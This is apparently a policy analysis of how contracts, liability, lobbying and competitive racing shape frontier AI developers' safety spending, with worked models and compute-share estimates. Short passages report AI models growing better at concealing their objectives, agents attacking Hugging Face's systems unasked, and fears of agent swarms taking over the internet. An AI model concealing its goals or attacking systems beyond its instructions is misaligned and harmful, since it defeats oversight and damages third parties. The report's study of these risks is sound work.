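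On 26 June the department allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Another developer agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models to a small group first.

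The restrictions quickly led to more safety work, but it is unclear how much danger the new safeguards removed. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, an attacker could have used one of those instead. The government also published no standard that a model had to meet, so other developers couldn't tell what they needed to fix.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell caution from punishment. The same administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers less than four months earlier, so the company had good reason to be suspicious. But the government had a plausible security concern and lifted the restrictions after 18 days, which fits a hasty safety decision at least as well as it fits punishment. If officials had to state their evidence and apply the same test to every developer, companies would have less reason to suspect a political motive.

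### Government shareholdings

The government could also become a part-owner of its suppliers. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel. That month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials were discussing stakes in defence companies.

A similar stake in an AI developer would give the government a financial reason to avoid strict rules. If it owned 10 percent of a developer worth $500 billion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 2 percent would cost the government $1 billion. That is small compared with the federal budget or the damage from a catastrophe, but officials would see the loss immediately and would not see an accident that the rule prevented.

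In principle, a government that owns shares in a company could also press it to spend more on safety. The Intel deal would be a poor model, because it gave the government no board seat and no special right to information. A regulator can demand safety tests without owning any shares.

### Effects on safety work

Some contracts pay for safety work directly. The four developers' contracts with the Defense Department included "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told The Intercept that the developers' claim to expertise in this was dubious. The developers do know more than most people about their next models, but they have little reason to emphasise a danger that would make the military stop buying from them. The department could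 reduce this problem by paying independent researchers to make their own forecasts and comparing these with the developers' forecasts.

Military customers also need models that work reliably under pressure, because a model that misidentifies a target endangers the army using it. Their demand could pay for useful research. However, the January memorandum suggests that the department's leaders were willing to accept less reliability in return for speed.

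These contracts are too small to much affect how much developers can spend on safety. The terms attached to them matter more. A developer may write weaker limits into its policies, or avoid criticising the government, because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. However, Anthropic kept its two limits, and its sales still grew rapidly. A court order suspended the sanctions within a month, so it is impossible to know how the company would have fared without the order.

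Officials may also hesitate to regulate a company whose models they rely on. If a law let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model that the military used every day, the military would probably object. The June restrictions suggest that such reliance does not always deter officials, because agencies including the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos before the Commerce Department restricted it. But this was one short episode involving a company already out of favour, so it is weak evidence of how the government would treat a supplier it liked.

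When the government buys from several developers, it can regulate any one of them more easily because it can manage without that developer, but it can also more easily punish a developer for keeping a safety limit. Congress could solve much of that problem by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. The Defense Department asks its suppliers to allow every lawful use, so a change in the law would apply to all of them, and no developer would lose business to a rival by insisting on the same limits.

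## How rules, liability and competition change what firms spend on safety

Developers decide for themselves how much to spend on most safety work. They weigh its cost against what an accident would cost them, which may be far less than it would cost everyone else. They may also worry that a less careful rival will overtake them. Lobbying can change both considerations.

### Why a company spends too little

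Suppose an AI system could cause an accident that does $100 billion of damage, mostly to people who are neither customers nor shareholders of its developer. If courts would make the developer pay for all the damage, it has a strong financial reason to prevent the accident. If courts would make it pay for only a tenth, it can ignore the other $90 billion when it sets its safety budget.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let H be the harm, λ the share of it that the company must pay, p₀ the probability of an accident if the company spends nothing on safety, and s its safety spending. Suppose that each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, at a rate k, so the probability of an accident falls to p₀e^(−ks). The company then wants to minimise:

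s + λH·p₀·e^(−ks)

It should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected liability by exactly a dollar, which happens when kλH·p₀·e^(−ks) = 1. Solving for s gives:

s* = ln(k·p₀·λH)/k

The table uses H = $100 billion, p₀ = 10 percent and k = 0.01 per $1 million, so each extra $1 million removes about 1 percent of the remaining risk.

| Share of harm the company pays (λ) | Safety spending | Probability of an accident | Company's expected liability | Expected loss to others |
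|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $460 million | 0.1% | $100 million | 0 |
| 50% | $390 million | 0.2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $230 million | 1% | $100 million | $900 million |
| 1% | 0 | 10% | $100 million | $9.9 billion |

If the company has to pay for only a tenth of the harm instead of all of it, it halves its safety spending, and an accident becomes ten times as likely. Its expected liability doesn't change, because it pays a tenth as much ten times as often. Its whole gain is the $230 million it no longer spends on safety, while other people can expect to lose $900 million.

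These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values of p₀ and k for a frontier model. They may be getting harder to estimate. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company's share prospectus warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A company that can't tell how much risk a project removes could spend the wrong amount even if it were fully liable.

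### What lower liability is worth

In this example, a company would gain $230 million from a law that cut its liability by 90%. A $3 million lobbying campaign, roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI each spent on federal lobbying in 2025, would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of such a law by more than 1.3 percentage points. If the law passed, the company would cut its safety spending by about 77 times the cost of the campaign, whereas paying for the campaign could displace at most $3 million of safety spending. The law would also cover competitors, so five identical developers would together cut their safety spending by more than $1.1 billion.

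Lobbyists can lower a developer's expected liability by weakening disclosure rules, even if they don't ask for immunity. A victim who can't find out which tests the developer ran may be unable to prove that it was careless, so the developer can expect to pay for a smaller share of the harm it causes.

Direct safety requirements work differently. If a law required $300 million of testing, a company facing full liability would already be spending more than that and might change nothing. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would have to spend another $70 million. But the penalty has to be large enough to make compliance worthwhile. The $3 million maximum fine for repeat violations of New York's RAISE Act would not be enough unless the company also feared bad publicity or a lawsuit.

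### Bankruptcy and insurance

A strict liability law has less effect on a company that can't pay the full damages. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A company with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than $20 billion, so it has the same incentive to spend on safety as a richer company that must pay a fifth of a $100 billion loss. In the example, it would spend about $300 million instead of $460 million. It would gain nothing by lobbying for a $20 billion cap on damages, because bankruptcy already limits its losses to that amount.

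Anthropic could pay for quite a large accident. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money. Liability is weakest against the largest catastrophes, because once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, a worse one costs it nothing extra.

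Insurers could encourage safety by charging careless developers higher premiums. However, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a good argument for requiring some safety work before release, since such a rule doesn't depend on the company being able to pay for the damage afterwards.

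### Customers, staff and founders

A company can also lose customers after an accident. If the company in the example would lose $20 billion of business on top of its legal liability, cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 would reduce its safety spending from about $480 million to $340 million, which is still a large drop but much smaller than before.

A careless developer might not bear all of this loss. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. If customers blame every AI company for one company's accident, that company has less reason to prevent it, and more careful developers have more reason to want rules for their competitors.

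Researchers can also reward safety through their choice of employer. Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers. He concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

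Customers don't always want more safety. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate research, and that competitors sometimes win business by advertising more permissive models. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that the market will reward safe systems, but also describes safety work as resource-intensive, with an uncertain return.

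Companies do not always try to minimise their costs. Anthropic's founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, so they could spend more on safety than other shareholders would like. This control would also let them spend less, even if other shareholders objected.

### Compliance that prevents few accidents

A rule can raise safety spending without making anyone safer. For example, it could lead a company to spend $100 million on documents that prevent no accidents.

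For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. Most had little authority over products and had to persuade the teams that did. They had more success when they could argue that regulation called for a change or that the change would improve the product. They struggled to get action on problems that fitted neither argument.

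Regulation therefore gave these employees some power but also narrowed what they could achieve. The study covers ethics teams rather than work on catastrophic risks, and it relies on the employees' own accounts, but safety teams could easily have the same problem. If a law requires tests only for biological weapons, a researcher who wants to study deception may find it harder to get computing time.

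Ahlawat and colleagues also discuss earlier privacy research, which found that companies produced extensive documentation but gave privacy staff little influence over products. Regulators could make this less likely by testing safeguards themselves instead of only reading about them.

### How a race reduces safety

Competition can reduce safety even if everyone would suffer from a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, without courts, customers or regulators.

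Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s. Here s is a number between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety) instead of a sum of money. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

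Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team then avoids losing e. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

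s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, they choose complete safety.

When the importance of skill (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking risks. Halving enmity would bring the five-team risk down to 60 percent. Safety also falls when skill matters less, because skimping on precautions then has more effect on who wins.

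If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The stronger team always wins, but it has to cut safety enough to make competing unattractive to the weaker one. It can be careful if it has a large lead, but takes hardly any precautions if the two are almost equal. Publishing evidence about capabilities could therefore increase the danger, although it also helps governments prepare.

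These percentages are not forecasts. The model's most important assumptions are that only one team can win and that skimping on safety helps it do so. So far, Yeni Şafak notes, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the AI market for long. But more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so even a short delay can be expensive. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic is right, a temporary lead could become permanent, making the race more like the one in the model.

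The second assumption fails when safety work also improves the product. Each team in the model chooses only once, so the model leaves out agreements in which developers stay careful as long as they can check that the others do too.

### Why a company might ask for rules that bind it

The racing model can also explain why a company would lobby for stricter rules. Suppose one of the two teams raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8 while the other stays at 0.5. The careful team's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to about 25 percent, and its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.20. If a law makes both teams choose 0.8, each keeps an even chance of winning and its expected payoff rises to 0.40. Both teams would therefore prefer the law, even though either would lose by raising its safety to 0.8 alone.

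Anthropic has made a similar argument. In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Lawfare, a leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

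In June 2026 Amodei called for regulation that went beyond transparency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, which makes manufacturers test aircraft before they fly. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the systems of Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

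Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show much dangerous behaviour. By 2026 researchers could study deception and cyberattacks in real systems, so he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to use the time to improve operations, alignment, testing and research into what happens inside models.

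His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only the first, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second was common safety standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democracies, and the third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Antitrust law could impede the second step. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that antitrust law might deter developers even from testing models together, sharing safety information and pooling resources, all of which could make safety work cheaper.

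### The dispute over slowing down

OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would also admit embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also supported Amodei's essay, but he doubted that research would slow down and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not address Amodei's first concern, which was that a developer could use a dangerous model internally to build the next one.

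There was less agreement about who should enforce a slowdown. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought companies would pace themselves safely, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump rejected new rules and called the fears "a hoax". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

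Altman and Huang's position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. If one company won't stop while its competitors carry on, an informal understanding could fail as soon as one of them sees an advantage in breaking it. Embedded evaluators might help by letting each company check whether the others were complying.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's employees, does similar work and earns a fifth as much may eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its accounting fraud.

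This is a strong argument for giving evaluators legal powers and secure public funding. It is a weaker argument for having no evaluators, since even those who can only report what they see may discover something the company would have kept quiet. Karpf also says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. They may, but shared safety rules can benefit both a company and the public, as they do in the racing model.

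Anthropic's own behaviour gave critics further grounds for criticism. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that ten days after the essay, the company released what it called its best and most powerful model yet. Anthropic replied that its call for a slower pace was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research. The essay says that pacing wouldn't mean halting technical progress, but it also says "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and readers could reasonably have expected the slowdown to start sooner.

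Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with a company that wants common rules but won't go far beyond its competitors. In a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a planned share sale, warns that the company's precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down alone. But prospectuses are not a reliable guide to what managers believe, because companies have a reason to list even dangers they consider remote. John Coffee, a securities lawyer cited in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, explains that disclosing risks limits a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes.

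Developers sometimes delay releases even when their competitors don't. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. In late September OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. These decisions show that developers can still be cautious despite competition, at least when the delay is short or the danger is obvious, but not that a company would give up its lead for a year.

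### Whether recent rules have changed practice

There is little evidence on how the new laws have affected safety budgets or staffing. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice are both recent, and developers were changing their safety practices for other reasons at the same time.

A law that holds companies to their promises, as SB 53 does, gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, says the framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. A binding framework could still be worth more than a voluntary one that looks more ambitious, but it can't do much if the company is free to rewrite it whenever a promise becomes inconvenient.

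Direct government action has had a clearer effect. For example, Anthropic agreed to stronger cybersecurity safeguards to end the Commerce Department's restrictions in June 2026. But losing access to the market threatens a firm much more than a fine of a few million dollars.

Although no law required it, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. They acted after the attack on Hugging Face and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The companies may also have hoped to influence the rules that Congress was considering, so the prospect of regulation could have contributed.

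Comparing the same developers before and after a law took effect would provide better evidence. Researchers could count safety staff, measure the computing used for safety work, and record how long each company tests a model before using or releasing it. They could also compare companies just above the $500 million revenue cutoff for SB 53's exemption with similar companies just below it. If only the companies above the cutoff increased their safety work, the law would be a likely cause. But so few developers are close to the cutoff that one unusual company could change the result.

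## Whether political spending takes money from safety work

Political spending could also reduce safety work even if it changes no rules, by using money that a developer would otherwise have spent on safety. Anthropic has published enough about its computing and finances for a rough test of this. For other frontier developers, outsiders can do little more than ask how small a safety budget would have to be for the political spending to matter.

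### When a donation would displace safety research

Suppose a developer plans to spend $6 million of its $100 million budget on safety, then decides to spend an extra $1 million on lobbying. If it raises another $1 million from investors, the safety budget doesn't change. If it can't raise more and cuts every item by the same proportion, the safety budget falls by about $60,000. The safety budget falls by the full $1 million only if managers take all the money from it.

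Political spending directly takes money from safety work only if a company's budget is fixed and the company chooses to cut safety rather than something else. Executives' personal donations, such as Greg Brockman's, can't have this effect because they don't come from the company's budget.

Anthropic does not seem to have to cut other spending to fund its political spending. It had about $131 billion on hand at the end of June 2026, and thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion. Its federal lobbying in those six months and its February donation to Public First Action came to about $23.5 million, less than 0.02 percent of its cash on hand.

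Computing power is much scarcer at Anthropic than money. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company's statement in its prospectus that customer demand "exceeds available compute". Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and lobbying uses none of it. If the company had saved the $23.5 million, it could have rented some extra chips at short notice, usually at a higher price, but safety researchers would still have had to compete with other teams for them.

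Even a rich company, however, can fix a department's budget. If a developer's policy and safety staff shared one departmental budget, hiring a lobbyist might mean employing one fewer safety researcher. Nobody outside the company would know unless it published the department's accounts. A start-up with six months of money left could face the same choice across the whole business.

### What Anthropic measured

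By Anthropic's figure, 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of this safety work.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research computing used for AI-driven research. The Business Times, which carried a Reuters report, and Infobae both describe it as safety's share of the computing within AI-driven research. Ghaffary reports a range of 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research being done", which fits the Reuters version. That version is much better supported and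 probably correct. The accounts agree on the 6 percent figure, so a comparison with political spending can rely on it alone.

The 6 percent is a low estimate that leaves out work serving safety and capability equally. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Anthropic left out the separate computing used for safety classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests and answers. That amount could be large, since a classifier may have to run every time a customer uses the model.

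Safety's share of the research budget may also be higher than its share of computing. Suppose a developer spends three-quarters of its research budget on computing and the rest on staff pay. If safety work gets 6 percent of the computing and 20 percent of the pay, it gets 9.5 percent of the budget.

One week is a small sample. If a developer starts a huge training run, safety's share of computing will fall that week even if every safety experiment continues unchanged. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly, which would show whether July was typical.

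Anthropic's prospectus discloses a commitment to pay Google at least $111.1 billion for computing but, according to The Indian Express, gives no total for safety spending.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable share. The day before Anthropic released its measurements, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and described six cases. Such reports may be more useful than a budget for judging whether safety work succeeds, but they don't show how much safety work a company pays for.

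In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much.

Outside estimates can't show how AI developers divide their computing between safety and capability work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the total computing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI use for research, training and serving customers. Analysts can estimate how many chips a company has from sales and data centres, but the same chip can be used to test a model for deception and then to train its successor, so working out the split requires the company's own records.

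A company that sells shares to the public must disclose more, but not necessarily about safety. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed spending figures when they listed in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Securities law doesn't require companies to report safety spending separately, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't do so, although it describes safety as central to the company's business.

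### Political spending compared with safety computing

Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing and infrastructure for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure in that period was $8.95 billion, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most about $640 million for free access to Claude.

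Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million. Anthropic's federal lobbying in the same six months cost about $3.5 million, or 1 percent of that amount. Its two donations to Public First Action total $40 million, or about 11 percent, but it made one of them in July, after the period ended. Lobbying and the February donation together equal 6.6 percent of the $356 million.

The estimate of safety computing could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table therefore compares political spending with safety computing if safety's share over the half-year was 3, 6 or 12 percent.

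| Safety's share of research computing | Safety computing | Lobbying, $3.5 million | Lobbying and February donation, $23.5 million | Both donations, $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $178 million | 2.0% | 13% | 22% |
| 6% | $356 million | 1.0% | 6.6% | 11% |
| 12% | $712 million | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The $356 million estimate has several weaknesses. It applies a share from one week in July to the six months before July. The $5.93 billion is an outside estimate, and it includes internal use of Claude that may have nothing to do with research, such as drafting contracts. If half of the $5.93 billion was such use, the safety figure would also fall by half. But the $356 million leaves out the pay of safety researchers, the classifiers and all the research that serves both purposes, so Anthropic's full spending on safety work could be much higher.

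The figure for political spending is also incomplete because it omits state lobbying, most advertising, and the pay of policy staff who don't lobby. Including these would raise the percentages, but they would have to total more than $330 million in six months for political spending to match even the computing part of the safety budget.

The result for lobbying is similar in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year. If 6 percent of that again went to safety, safety received $246 million, and the $3.1 million Anthropic spent on lobbying was about 1.3 percent of that amount. The computing estimate seems fairly good, since it comes to $6.8 billion with the cost of serving customers included, and Anthropic later reported $7.33 billion. The estimate of total expenses was much further off, at $9.7 billion against a reported $12.65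 billion, perhaps partly because it left out costs such as depreciation.

These percentages measure relative size, and political spending probably took far less than that from safety work. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, so its operating expenses were about $17 billion. About 2 percent of that went to safety computing. If Anthropic had covered the $23.5 million for its lobbying and the February donation by cutting every expense in proportion, safety computing would have lost about $500,000. It would have lost the full amount only if the company had cut nothing else, including marketing.

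The same calculation isn't possible for OpenAI, because its safety share is unknown. It spent about $2.2 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. That would be a tenth or more of its safety spending only if it spent $22 million or less on safety in those six months, which would be very little for a company of its size.

Meta is harder to judge. It spent about $13.1 million on lobbying on all subjects over the same period, and one of its super PACs pledged tens of millions more for state elections. If Meta spent $100 million on preventing serious harm from AI, its political spending could equal a large fraction of that. But Meta is one of the most profitable companies in the world and could easily pay for both, so a high ratio of political to safety spending would be better evidence of its priorities than of political spending taking money from safety work.

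### Capability research as the larger competitor

If 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing went to safety, the other 94 percent cost about $5.6 billion in the first half of 2026. That is nearly 16 times the amount for safety and about 240 times the combined cost of lobbying and the February donation. Some of this computing also served safety research, so not all of it competed with safety for money.

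Small changes in how Anthropic divides its computing matter more than its political budget. One percentage point of research computing was worth about $59 million over the half-year. That is more than the combined total Anthropic gave to Public First Action and spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic has similarly told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited computing, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express. It also said it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to keep up with other companies. A manager choosing between a two-week safety experiment and a training run for the next model knows that customers will notice a delayed model much sooner than a missing experiment.

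Anthropic uses one shared pool of chips for customers and research. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so each chip it sets aside for research now costs it more in lost sales. This makes safety research more expensive even if the price of chips stays the same, but it makes capability research more expensive too.

AI developers sometimes put safety first. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. It also expects its published measurements to change if developers agree to slow down together. If the share devoted to safety rose under such an agreement, that would be good evidence that competition had been holding it down.

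Research spending has also grown quickly. Tom's Hardware's estimate for training, research and internal use rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion a year later. If safety had kept a constant 6 percent share, its computing would have risen from $72 million to $356 million. Anthropic has not published a share for 2025, so spending on safety computing may have grown more or less than this. Given growth on this scale, it is unlikely that a few million dollars of lobbying left no money for safety.

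### Safety's share of publications

Companies' publications give a rough indication of how their priorities have changed over a longer period. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind listed from 2023 onwards. An AI model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

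Safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic but rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI both increased their lobbying spending more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025, while their safety shares moved in opposite directions. These trends don't fit a simple explanation in which lobbying displaces safety research. However, two companies are far too few to settle the question, and many other things changed at both.

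Publications are also a poor measure of spending. The analysis relies on titles and counts a two-page blog post the same as a year-long project. The three companies also publish differently. DeepMind's list consists of papers, while OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for publishing a result as a blog post. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year (59 in about ten years), so one extra safety post could change the safety share of its posts for a year by more than 15 percentage points.

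A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less safety research. If Anthropic published 8 safety posts out of 10 one year and 12 out of 24 in a later year, safety's share would drop from 80 to 50 percent while the number of safety posts rose by half. The author acknowledges that Anthropic's safety work may not have shrunk and that its product teams may have started publishing more. Companies may also keep some safety findings secret, for example if they reveal how to get around a safeguard. The author suggests a better study would use research papers instead of blog posts.

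### Publishing how much goes to safety

Anthropic wants other developers to release measurements like its own. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's argument that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can verify much more easily that a cluster of chips ran for 1,000 hours than that a researcher spent an afternoon thinking about safety.

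Verifying what the chips were doing is harder. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for this, mainly so that governments or rival companies could confirm that a developer had slowed down. The developer would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and what code and data it used. It would measure different chips in a common unit, use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. An outside auditor would check the records.

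Dean and Larsen suggest putting the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a regulation with strong penalties. Executives who could be sued over a false number would have good reason to check it first.

The proposal includes an example in which a company uses 64 percent of its computing for capability research and 4 percent for other research. Other research would then be about 6 percent of the company's research computing, the same as Anthropic's safety share. But the example only illustrates the format, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's measurement.

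The definitions differ too. Dean and Larsen would count a project as capability work if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also improved safety. Anthropic counted evenly balanced work as capability work, but it is unclear how it classified projects that were mostly about safety but also made the model slightly better. Dean and Larsen's rule would count those as capability work, which might lower Anthropic's 6 percent figure.

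*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a strict rule because companies might reframe their work to escape a limit on capability research. A team that trains a model to write better code could describe the project as research into safer code. Westover and Sheffield would rather label some harmless work as capability research than let research that speeds up AI escape the limit. They would still exempt some safety work, partly so that companies could keep using their computing power for it.

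Dean and Larsen argue that, with extra safeguards, their system could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a fall in capability research from 66 percent of all computing to 20 percent, their example of a slowdown. But it might be far too imprecise for checking a safety budget. If they mean 6 percent of all computing, a company that reported devoting 6 percent to safety could be devoting almost none.

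A simpler improvement would be for companies to publish separate figures for safety-only work, work that serves both purposes, and classifiers, so that readers could apply their own definitions. Companies should also state the total from which they calculate the safety share, because Anthropic's $356 million is 6 percent of estimated spending on research computing, 4 percent of spending on all computing, and 2 percent of operating expenses.

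Disclosure puts the company that goes first at a disadvantage. Anthropic's 6 percent attracted headlines, while developers that published nothing avoided the comparison, even though their shares might have been smaller. A law requiring all large developers to publish their shares would remove this disadvantage.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't set a minimum budget for safety work, and Infosecurity Magazine's list of its measures doesn't include one. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies will aim to have their independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The committees could ask then what share of spending goes to safety, without waiting for Congress to act.

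### A minimum share for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

For Anthropic, one-third of $5.93 billion would have been almost $2 billion in the first half of 2026, about 5.6 times the estimate for safety computing. The comparison is imperfect because Bengio and co-authors meant whole budgets, not only computing, and counted ethical use as well as safety. Even so, political money could not have come close to filling the gap. If Anthropic had put the $23.5 million it spent on lobbying and donations in those six months into safety research instead, safety's share would have risen from 6 to about 6.4 percent.

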